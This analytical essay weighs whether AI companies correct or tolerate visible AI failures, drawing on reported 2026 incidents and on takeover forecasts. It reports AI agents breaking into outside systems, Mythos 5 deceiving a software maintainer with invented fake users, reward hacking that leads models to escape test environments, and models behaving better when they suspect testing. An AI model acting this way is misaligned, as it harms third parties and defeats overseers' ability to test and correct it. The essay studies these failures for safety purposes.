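It was clear which models were responsible, but less clear what had gone wrong. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the models had arguably been reasonable to think their targets were simulated. By the end of August it was blaming the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as poor security. The opposite happened at NASA, where each investigation made the damage seem more acceptable.

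A case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made the innocent explanation harder to defend. In a July test, the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive the person who maintained it, although the institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better only because they suspected a test.

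Anthropic also ran an experiment to find out what causes such behaviour. It trained a model on 80 of its own training exercises in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulated versions of that summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before the extra training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Anthropic concluded that a lot of reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take a long series of harmful actions to finish a task, though it does not think this is the only cause of such incidents.

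Anthropic had been trying to remove exercises like these since before the incidents came to light. In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises for problems. These measures took time and show that Anthropic did not simply ignore the danger.

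However, new exercises had been arriving faster than Anthropic could check them. In some cases, human reviewers also dismissed automated warnings about faulty exercises as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in training longer than they should have. This resembles the process Vaughan described. The reviewers saw a sign of danger and judged it acceptable, perhaps because so many warnings really were false.

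### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious runs, and paused the riskier training exercises for several weeks. It admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, and it added more, including a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to commit to stricter precautions. By the end of August, the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk exercises remained on hold.

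Anthropic then agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Without the investigation, outsiders would have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of its own mistakes.

Optimists can take some encouragement from this. One company's disclosure led Anthropic, a competitor, to search its own records within two days, and Anthropic published what it found a week later. No law required Anthropic to search, and without the other company's disclosure it might never have discovered the break-ins, because the victims had seen nothing and so were unlikely to report them.

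But most of the changes made tests safer to run, and a company can pause tests for a few weeks far more easily than it can go a few months without new models. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley said it was reckless of OpenAI to continue testing after detecting the agents' behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in September. OpenAI slowed down in August and Anthropic in November, but neither presented its slowdown as a direct reaction to the break-ins.

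The incidents may also have had indirect effects. Anthropic noted that they had led people to talk more about slowing AI development, and called for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to slow down together "as soon as possible". It is hard to say how much of the later restraint would have happened anyway, but the break-ins at least gave people inside the companies who supported a slowdown a better argument.

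### What Washington did

Governments did less. In August, White House officials met the leading AI companies to discuss how the government would handle their most advanced models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Under the resulting framework, companies can let the government test a model for up to 30 days before release. But according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, the programme is voluntary and leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Officials had been working on the framework since 2 June, weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so it was not a response to the break-ins.

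ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that senators from both parties separately demanded information from OpenAI in response to the incidents, and that Hawley sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, lists three proposals, none of which had a date for a vote: Kennedy's kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and a safety bill from Hawley.

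A fourth effort looked more promising because its negotiators included the Republican majority leader, John Thune, as well as Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive for this bill. If so, one employee's public protest may have influenced these senators more than the break-ins did.

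Within days, the chances of quick action had faded. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the opportunity to act before November's elections "essentially shut". According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), only a weak measure on electricity costs still had a plausible chance before then.

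At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told lawmakers, "These are our warning shots." Liu reports that the senators largely accepted the danger but disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught between the danger and the risk of falling behind. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which controls its internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify.

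This is competitive pressure between states, and it can make an alarming event speed up development instead of slowing it. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 frightened Americans. Congress responded by spending much more on science and education, and the two countries raced each other into space. A serious accident at an American AI company might lead to restrictions, but an equally alarming display of superior Chinese AI could have the opposite effect.

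The United States could hold companies liable for accidents without adopting a policy of slowing down. Hawley wanted companies to pay for whatever damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told senators that existing law might cover some of it, but that criminal laws often require proof of what a human intended. Ohm suggested strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order against further unauthorised access rather than money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

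Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the problem that many incidents may never become public. Liability and public pressure both depend on somebody finding out. An airline cannot conceal a crash, but the organisations that Claude broke into did not know about the break-ins.

Congress's failure to pass a law in ten weeks before an election is weak evidence for the pessimist case. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. These accidents were also not very serious, since nobody died and no one has reported large losses. They are more like the O-ring damage found on earlier shuttle flights than the loss of Challenger.

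The polls closest to the incidents were taken too early to measure the public's reaction, but they show that many Americans were already uneasy. In February, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The day before Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, Semafor reported a poll by Gallup and Bentley University in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Only 27 percent trusted businesses to use it responsibly. This unease is a reason to expect a stronger reaction to an AI accident as deadly as the Lion Air crash than to the incidents in 2026.

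## Does the argument survive if AI progress becomes very fast?

Public anger after a deadly accident would help only if it came in time. In Christiano's stories from 2019 and 2021, companies and governments use AI widely for years before people lose control, which leaves time for inquiries and new laws. By late 2026, several well-informed people, including Christiano, thought there might be far less time.

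### How long a correction takes

To correct a failure, someone has to notice it, find its cause, get the people in charge to agree on a response, and carry it out. Money and effort can shorten each step only so far, because investigators need several cases to recognise a pattern and retraining a large model can take weeks.

The break-ins of 2026 give a rough idea of how long it takes to find and fix such failures. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first break-in and about another month to conclude that its models' habits were part of the cause, and fixing those habits takes even longer.

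Suppose the whole cycle takes six months. Suppose also that capability means the amount of skilled work a system can do in a day, and that people can no longer correct AI systems once they are about 1,000 times as capable as today's, which is ten doublings:

| Capability doubles every | Growth during one correction | Corrections completed in time | Cycle that would keep growth to 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
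| Year | 1.4 times | 20 | 6 months |
| Six months | 2 times | 10 | 3 months |
| Three months | 4 times | 5 | 6 weeks |
| Month | 64 times | 1 | 2 weeks |

If AI capability doubles every year, the fix arrives when the newest model is 1.4 times as capable as the one that failed, so the fix has a fair chance of still working. If capability doubles every month, the newest model is 64 times as capable by then, and people get one complete attempt at a fix instead of 20.

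AI could speed up the corrections too. Suppose noticing and diagnosing a failure take four of the six months, and AI does both ten times faster. If people still need two months to agree and act, the cycle shrinks to 2.4 months. Capability that doubles every month would still grow about fivefold in that time. People would also have to trust the AI's diagnosis.

Capability has no agreed unit, so the table illustrates a relationship and is not a forecast. The best recent measurement of speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer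 1.3 or 3 times. Including other developers' models lowers its estimate to 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

If the central estimate is right, a correction that takes six months now has to deal with what used to be a year's progress. Anthropic's models would have improved about as much during METR's eleven-week inquiry as they once did in five months.

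Still, going from yearly to monthly doubling would be a twelvefold acceleration, far larger than any METR found. People who expect something like it are relying on a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that this loop will produce so much progress in one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

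### Christiano's forecast

Christiano has changed his mind even more. In 2021 he told the podcaster Daniel Filan that there was a 5 to 10 percent chance of AI doing most things much faster than people within ten years, and perhaps a 50 percent chance within 40. He expected one to five years to pass between AI that doubled human productivity and AI that made human labour obsolete. He considered this a relatively long gap by the standards of people who worried about alignment. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist, would see a good chance of it lasting only a month.

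In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He described the risk of an AI takeover in that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in the first of his three Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even if they did.

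These numbers are reasonably consistent. A 50 percent risk over three years would be about 21 percent a year if spread evenly, and Christiano expects much of it to come after the first year. If a takeover within the year required superintelligence, a 10 percent risk of takeover and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence would imply that superintelligence led to a takeover at least 30 percent of the time.

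These are one man's judgements, though, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that his reasons include METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. In the short term, he worries most about AI doing more and more of the research that improves AI.

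### Why a worried company might not stop

Models can become more capable before a company fixes a problem only if development continues in the meantime. A company that stops at the first sign of trouble can spend six months or five years on the problem, and its model will be no more capable when development resumes. Fast progress is therefore much less dangerous if companies can stop without losing much.

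Christiano thinks a company with poor security would lose a lot by stopping. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anybody with a copy and enough computers can run it. If a company saw its most powerful model going wrong and held it back, Christiano sees a good chance that the model, or the methods for building it, would then leak or be stolen. Whoever got them could carry on from where the company stopped.

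Theft does more damage to a company that has stopped racing than to one that continues, because continued progress soon makes the stolen work out of date. If a developer with a six-month lead needs six months for a correction, and the chance of a serious theft is 10 percent a month, a rival has a 47 percent chance of getting its work before the correction is finished. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of racing, a leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, so a theft that eliminated the lead would also eliminate the safety.

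Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security startup Hacktron got into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts, and argues that a hostile state could do far more. American companies often say they must race to stay ahead of China, but if China stole an AI that could do superhuman AI research, they would lose their lead just when they needed to use it for safety work.

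The argument has some gaps. A thief needs enough computing power to use a stolen model, and a government that steals a misaligned superintelligence also exposes itself to the danger. Companies could also use the threat of theft as an excuse never to stop. However, a company can improve its security without anyone else's agreement, which it would need to change a rival's behaviour. It also has a selfish reason to do so, since the model is its most valuable property.

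Christiano's answer is to stop improving training algorithms now, until companies can protect the results. He admitted that few people share this view. He estimated that better security would take at least several months to build, and possibly six to 12. If there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, even this correction could come too late. Weak security is close to a tolerated failure, although Anthropic gave better security as one reason for its delay in November.

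### From the whole economy to a few laboratories

In the fast version, the failures that matter happen inside AI companies, while AI systems do research on their successors, rather than in factories, banks and police forces as in the slow stories. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. If that is right, people could lose control of AI even if the economy did not depend on it.

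This removes several of the people who might insist on a correction. Customers can't complain about a model they have never used, so the commercial reward for fixing it (p in the example with three developers) is close to zero. Courts have no victims to compensate until it is late. Outside evaluators can help, but only as far as a company lets them. METR worked inside Anthropic with unusually good access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. Competition can therefore make failures harder to see as well as harder to fix.

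On the other hand, far fewer people have to agree to a correction. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs, whereas Congress spent months on the same events without passing a law. Christiano thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted one. The third and fourth steps of a correction might happen in days rather than years, as long as the few people who can take them are willing.

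They would be deciding about failures they have largely seen already. In September, Amodei considered what would happen if a group of AI agents were as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Only the agents' capability would have to change. A fault that does little harm today could therefore become ruinous within one or two correction cycles, without anyone discovering anything new about it.

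Fast progress also shortens the time a patch stays useful. Patel summarises Christiano as saying that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. That could mean several years if a new generation arrives every year, but only a few months if one arrives every month. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving themselves. Lifland and his colleagues also take that plan into account, and they do not think people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

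### When stopping is no longer possible

Both versions end with people unable to reverse what they have done, but for different reasons.

In 2021, Filan asked Christiano why people could not simply take work back from AI systems. Christiano answered that people would have nobody comparable to give the work to and might not know whether things were going well. He imagined a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability. If those systems turned out to have different goals, they might do far more damage than a little embezzlement, because they might already control whatever people would need to replace them. His default picture was of a rich person who owns a great deal on paper, gives orders that have no effect, and never finds out whom to hold responsible.

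This kind of irreversibility builds up gradually, and no single day stands out as the last chance.

In the Hinton Lectures, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in charge and anyone who tried to stop them, including the president, would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. By this definition, a takeover could happen even if people still understood their economy, could run it perfectly well without the new systems, and had lost only the power to turn them off.

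In the fast version, stopping is technically easy until shortly before it becomes impossible, because a company can shut down a research model without closing any hospitals or power stations. This makes it harder to explain why nobody stops in time. The argument about theft therefore matters a great deal, because without theft or some other threat from rivals, the people in charge would have little to lose by waiting.

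### More time than Christiano expects

All of this depends on very fast progress, and some researchers doubt it will happen. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind thinks full automation is about as likely to come after 2040 as before. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil said the main disagreement was over a "software-only singularity", the idea that AI can keep finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of computers and data. Each improvement would speed up the next, so that, say, ten years of progress happen in six months. He saw too little evidence for this and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent, and expected misaligned AI to be in control within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially.

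Fourteen years would leave time for 28 six-month corrections. Whether people made them would depend on the same factors as in the slower version of the argument, such as who pays for a correction and whether patches fix the underlying cause. Erdil's forecast therefore doesn't refute the slow version. It weakens the fast version but doesn't rule it out, since a 10 to 20 percent chance is not negligible. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that society needed a workable plan in either case.

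They also discussed whether misalignment would itself slow down AI's improvement of AI, and there is a good case that it would. A model that fakes an experiment wastes its company's computing power and misdirects the next experiment, so the company has to fix the faking before its research can move at full speed. But Greenblatt's point about work that is hard to check applies here. A company will fix whatever visibly slows its research, but it may leave a fault that only makes the next model less trustworthy.

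### Would anyone see the last failure?

Fast progress creates another problem for the visible-but-tolerated view, because the last failure might not be visible in time. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to detect things starting to go wrong and respond properly. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, saying the problems would probably go unnoticed until it was too late.

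If capability had been doubling every month while the April break-ins went unnoticed, then by the time Anthropic found out, its newest models would have been eight times as capable as the ones that had misbehaved. Researchers would always be studying the failures of models that companies had already replaced. They would have fewer user reports, and new abilities could appear before anyone had built a test for them, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro's control over its written reasoning.

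In that case the silent-onset view would be right about the final failure, but the earlier failures are public. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes Christiano telling his Toronto audience about one of them, the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which Mythos 5 also invented fake users to pressure the software's maintainer. Tolerating such failures would do harm at this earlier stage, when companies hand AI research to models they know sometimes cheat.

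This faster version is in one way easier to believe than Christiano's 2019 account, which requires a whole society to put up with worsening failures for years. The faster version requires only a few companies to carry on for some months despite faults they already know about, as several did in 2026. But those months must also be enough time for AI to escape human control, and Erdil and Christiano still disagree widely about whether they would be.

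## Does seeing failures today count for or against this view?

Optimists and pessimists can both feel vindicated by the same AI failure. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They extracted 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence and compared them in thousands of pairs. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. They disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed about the state of the technology and how bad human extinction would be. They disagreed about how fast AI would become capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

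These are guests on one podcast, and they may not have given their real reasons. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a failure both sides expected gives neither much reason to change its mind.

### Fire or burnt toast?

An observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off in nine out of ten house fires and in eight out of ten cases of burnt toast. Someone who hears the alarm learns that something is burning, but almost nothing about which of the two it is, because the likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

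The same reasoning applies to three hypotheses about AI failures: that people will fix the important ones in time (correction), that they will leave many of them in place (tolerance), and that the dangerous ones will not become visible until it is too late (silent onset).

In this illustrative example, each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third. Frequent visible failures have a probability of 0.8 under correction, 0.9 under tolerance and 0.3 under silent onset. Multiplying each of these by one third and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives updated probabilities of 0.40 for correction, 0.45 for tolerance and 0.15 for silent onset.

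Visible failures therefore support the visible-but-tolerated view mainly at the expense of silent onset. They hardly count against the optimists at all.

Later failures add little evidence for tolerance over correction, because optimists of this kind also expected a long series of failures. Multiplying the odds by 1.125 for each new failure would therefore overstate the evidence, since ten failures would then make tolerance more than three times as probable as correction.

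A company's response to a failure is better evidence. In his April article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that misalignment in today's models is some evidence about future models, but also evidence about how AI companies will operate, including how sloppy they will be when rushed.

### Persistence and delay

Two further observations would do more to separate correction from tolerance. Researchers might find that failures persist from one generation of models to the next on work that is hard to check. Suppose this has a probability of 0.3 under correction, 0.8 under tolerance and 0.5 under silent onset. Alternatively, leading developers might accept costly delays in order to fix problems. Suppose this has a probability of 0.6 under correction, 0.2 under tolerance and 0.4 under silent onset. Starting from the results above, and allowing for rounding, the probabilities become:

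| Observed in addition to frequent failures | Correction | Tolerance | Silent onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Failures persist on hard-to-check work | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Leading developers accept costly delays | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Both, as separate pieces of evidence | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Suppose someone starts out thinking that AI failures are equally likely to be tolerated or corrected. Seeing failures persist would make tolerance three times as probable as correction, while seeing costly delays would make correction nearly three times as probable as tolerance. After seeing both, they would again consider the two about equally probable.

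By December 2026 there was some evidence of both persistent failures and delays. Models still cut corners on difficult work, while OpenAI had shelved a model and Anthropic had postponed a training run. But these observations may not be independent. If companies correct failures, a persistent failure should make them delay, so seeing both together would be more probable under correction than the table assumes, and would favour correction somewhat.

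### Changing the numbers

Other reasonable people would choose other numbers. The next table shows how some changes affect the result after researchers have seen both frequent failures and persistence on hard-to-check work:

| Change to the example | Correction | Tolerance | Silent onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Start with 0.8 on correction and 0.1 on each of the others | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
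| Raise the probability of persistence under correction from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Raise the probability of visible failures under silent onset from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

A confident optimist can see both things and remain an optimist, although the probability of tolerance should more than double, from 0.10 to 0.26.

The persistence of failures is also weaker evidence that companies tolerate them if they are unable, rather than unwilling, to fix work that nobody can easily check. If failures were as likely to persist when companies tried to fix them as when companies tolerated them, their persistence would not help show which was happening.

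MIRI would probably consider 0.3 too low for visible failures under silent onset. *The Problem* argues that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence do not appear in weaker, safer systems, but MIRI still expects those systems to misbehave in other ways. The paper says developers get today's AI into "apparently-obedient form" through long trial and error, and it treats Microsoft's Sydney as an example of what that apparent obedience hides. This version of silent onset predicts everyday failures, so seeing them does little to rule it out.

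The weight of the other observation, a costly delay, depends on how much the delay costs. Suppose companies that tolerate failures would still accept a cheap delay half the time, for the good publicity. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.5 leaves correction at 0.46 and tolerance at 0.43, almost equal. Anthropic's delay is hard to interpret because its shares rose when the news came out, so the delay may have cost it little.

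None of the figures in this example comes from counting real cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts probabilities of AI catastrophe with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to estimate that about 36 in 100 children died before age six. Anyone with those records could check his estimate, but there are no records of how often AI companies tolerate failures in worlds like this one. The example can still show which disagreements matter most, but it can't settle them.

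### Could anything count against the pessimists?

Some pessimists treat visible failures as a warning and a lack of visible failures as a sign that AI is hiding something, so they seem to count either outcome as evidence for their view.

The best-known version of this complaint is in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The paper criticizes the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that AI trained with current methods will have alien drives and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about earlier systems, not an example of a murderous superintelligence, and say that a theory without such predictions is "functionally unfalsifiable".

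Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can learn little from an AI's friendliness, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, we should suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. They also think the book's examples of AI misbehaviour, which include blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, are rare and look like human vices rather than alien drives.

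The complaint is somewhat persuasive against silent onset but much less so against tolerance, which yields many predictions about present-day systems and the companies that sell them. Barnett and colleagues themselves think the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing AI, and give sycophancy and reward hacking as examples.

Evidence for tolerance can also be evidence against silent onset, and vice versa. If visible failures had been rare, the probabilities under the same illustrative numbers would have been 0.20 for correction, 0.10 for tolerance and 0.70 for silent onset. The probability of tolerance would have fallen by more than two thirds from its starting value.

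Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Christiano argued for gradual AI progress against Yudkowsky, who expected something much more sudden. A sudden jump leaves less time for failures to show, though their dispute is not quite about whether failures will show.

Frequent visible failures count against the two pessimist hypotheses taken together, lowering their combined probability from 0.67 to 0.60. Few visible failures would have raised it to 0.80. On these numbers, frequent failures had a two-thirds chance of happening, so the average of 0.60 and 0.80, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.67 again. The weighted average equals the starting probability whatever numbers one chooses. If one outcome would make a hypothesis more probable, the opposite outcome must therefore make it less probable, and a pessimist who would have become more worried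 either way has miscalculated.

A few quiet years would have made pessimism more probable in this example because the example leaves out a fourth possibility, Greenblatt's Easyland, where training simply works. Suppose all four hypotheses start with a probability of one quarter, and frequent visible failures have a probability of 0.1 in Easyland. Seeing frequent failures then raises the combined probability of the two pessimist hypotheses from 0.50 to 0.57, while not seeing them would lower it to 0.42.

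Whether failures support pessimism in general depends on which optimists it is being argued against. Frequent failures are strong evidence against optimists who expected hardly any trouble, but weak evidence against those who expected problems that would then be fixed.

### Testing for silence

Easyland and silent onset are harder to tell apart, because both predict well-behaved AI. Greenblatt suggests that people could know they were in Easyland if they were confident that their AI systems could not yet scheme without getting caught.

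Researchers can also test their ability to catch hidden misalignment by using model organisms, which are models made misaligned on purpose for study. Suppose auditors find nine out of ten faults that their colleagues have planted in such models, then examine a commercial model in the same way and find nothing. The probability of this result would be about 0.1 if the commercial model had a hidden fault and close to 1 if it didn't. If the probability of hidden misalignment was one third before the audit, it would fall to about 0.05.

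A fault that arises on its own may be harder to find than a planted one, so 0.05 is probably too low. MIRI would add that such tests cannot settle how a superintelligence would behave. It compares them to predicting how someone would use power over a country from how they use it in a board game, when they know they are being watched. The test is therefore better evidence about current models than about the ones MIRI fears most. But if auditors found hidden faults, that would strongly support silent onset, so at least part of the idea can be tested.

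### Changing one's mind, or changing the subject

If visible failures become rare over the next two years, a pessimist who expected such failures to be tolerated might say that the danger is now hidden. This could be a fair response to the evidence or a way of avoiding it.

Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.40 for correction, 0.45 for tolerance and 0.15 for silent onset, and that a fall in failures has a probability of 0.6 under correction or silent onset but only 0.1 under tolerance. After the fall, Bayes' rule gives 0.64 for correction, 0.12 for tolerance and 0.24 for silent onset. Silent onset is now more probable, so the pessimist is right to take it more seriously. But correction has gained much more, and the total for the two pessimist hypotheses has dropped from 0.60 to 0.36. An evasive pessimist instead adds all the probability that tolerance lost to silent onset, raising it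 to 0.48 and keeping the pessimist total at 0.60.

Shifting probability from tolerance to silent onset is therefore legitimate if the new evidence was more probable under silent onset, and if correction also gains the probability that the evidence supports. A specific reason to suspect concealment also helps, such as a model that behaves much better when it recognises a test.

It is easier to trust people who write down beforehand what would change their minds, as Greenblatt did in *How will we update about scheming?* (January 2025). He thought there was about a 25 percent chance that the first AI systems capable of replacing top human experts would be scheming, and described how much he expected later evidence to change that estimate.

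Yudkowsky and Soares have had more trouble with this. According to *IABIED: paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, they used to assume that AI would suddenly become enormously powerful. In their book they try to adopt a broader view, closer to that of mainstream researchers, but still seem to reason from the old assumption. It is reasonable to broaden a theory after learning something, but it would be evasive to drop the assumption that justified their confidence and remain just as confident.

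*The Problem* puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not step in soon. It relies mostly on silent onset, but also warns that cautious projects may halt while incautious ones rush ahead, and that clear evidence of danger may not produce the political will to stop. These arguments are compatible, since people could miss some dangers and tolerate others. But the essay does not say how much of the 90 percent depends on each argument, so a reader who doubts one cannot tell how far to lower the estimate.

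### What to watch

Four kinds of observation could help to separate correction from tolerance over the next few years:

| Observation | More likely under correction | More likely under tolerance | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from discovery to fix | Fixes arrive within a model generation or two | Known failures last for many generations | Some problems are slow to solve even for a company that is trying |
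| Recurrence after a fix | The failure stays away, even on new kinds of work | The same habit returns in another form | Researchers may be looking harder |
| Known faults at release | Few, and mostly minor | Many, including some that the company could reduce | A company that does not test has nothing to report |
| Costs accepted while rivals press on | Long delays, cancelled products, lower scores | Only fixes that are cheap or that customers reward | Companies publicise sacrifices and keep quiet about neglect |

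How quickly a failure is fixed and whether it returns are much more useful to know together. Speed alone would favor a quick fix followed by a relapse, which suggests a patch, over a slow fix that lasts, which suggests that someone removed the cause.

The answer also depends on which failures people count. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, within days of releasing it. OpenAI corrected this failure, but customers had noticed it and were mocking it in public, so a company that fixed only embarrassing failures would have done the same. Telling the hypotheses apart requires looking at failures that customers do not notice or do not mind, such as a model's willingness to lie to third parties when the business paying for it asks.

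What a company sacrifices to fix failures is most informative when a rival visibly gains. If Anthropic's training delay lasts beyond January and competitors use the time to win its customers, that will be better evidence of correction than the six weeks announced so far. Shortening the delay because a competitor has released something impressive would be good evidence of tolerance. The clearest evidence would be an outside evaluator's list of the known faults a company discussed before a release, what each would take to fix, and what the company decided.

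### Does each failure teach the next fix?

The optimists' best argument is that engineers learn from failures. Barnett and colleagues point out that cars, planes and electricity became safer because people used them, noticed problems and made adjustments. They say the same has happened with AI. OpenAI deployed its models, saw what went wrong and patched it. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, language models became far easier to control without anyone first discovering a general solution to alignment.

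On this reading, the many failures of the past few years are reassuring, because each one that a company corrects also shows developers what kind of thing can go wrong and gives them a method to try next time.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that engineers get only one try at the step that matters. People can correct their mistakes while an AI is weak, but once it is strong enough to kill everyone, their methods must already work. Barnett and colleagues doubt the line is that sharp. They say Microsoft would be difficult to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in a similar middle range, where the systems can resist control in some circumstances and people can still learn from what goes wrong.

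Some people in AI safety have come round to a similar view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job in December 2025 because current strategies seemed likely to be enough. Garriga-Alonso wrote that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", partly because progress has been smooth and no single new model gives its owner a decisive advantage. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

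Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" and expects companies to succeed in training away failures that are easy to detect. But companies have so far met only the easy versions of the alignment problem.

Hubinger uses a scale from his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as making steam engines work, as hard as the Apollo programme, or harder. If developers need only remove bad behaviour that they can see, alignment is near the steam engine end. That is only partly reassuring because, as *How hard a problem is alignment? My opinionated answer* points out, early steam engines frequently exploded and killed people for quite a while, even though they were useful. Hubinger thinks alignment could still be as hard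 as Apollo, and that little evidence so far rules this out.

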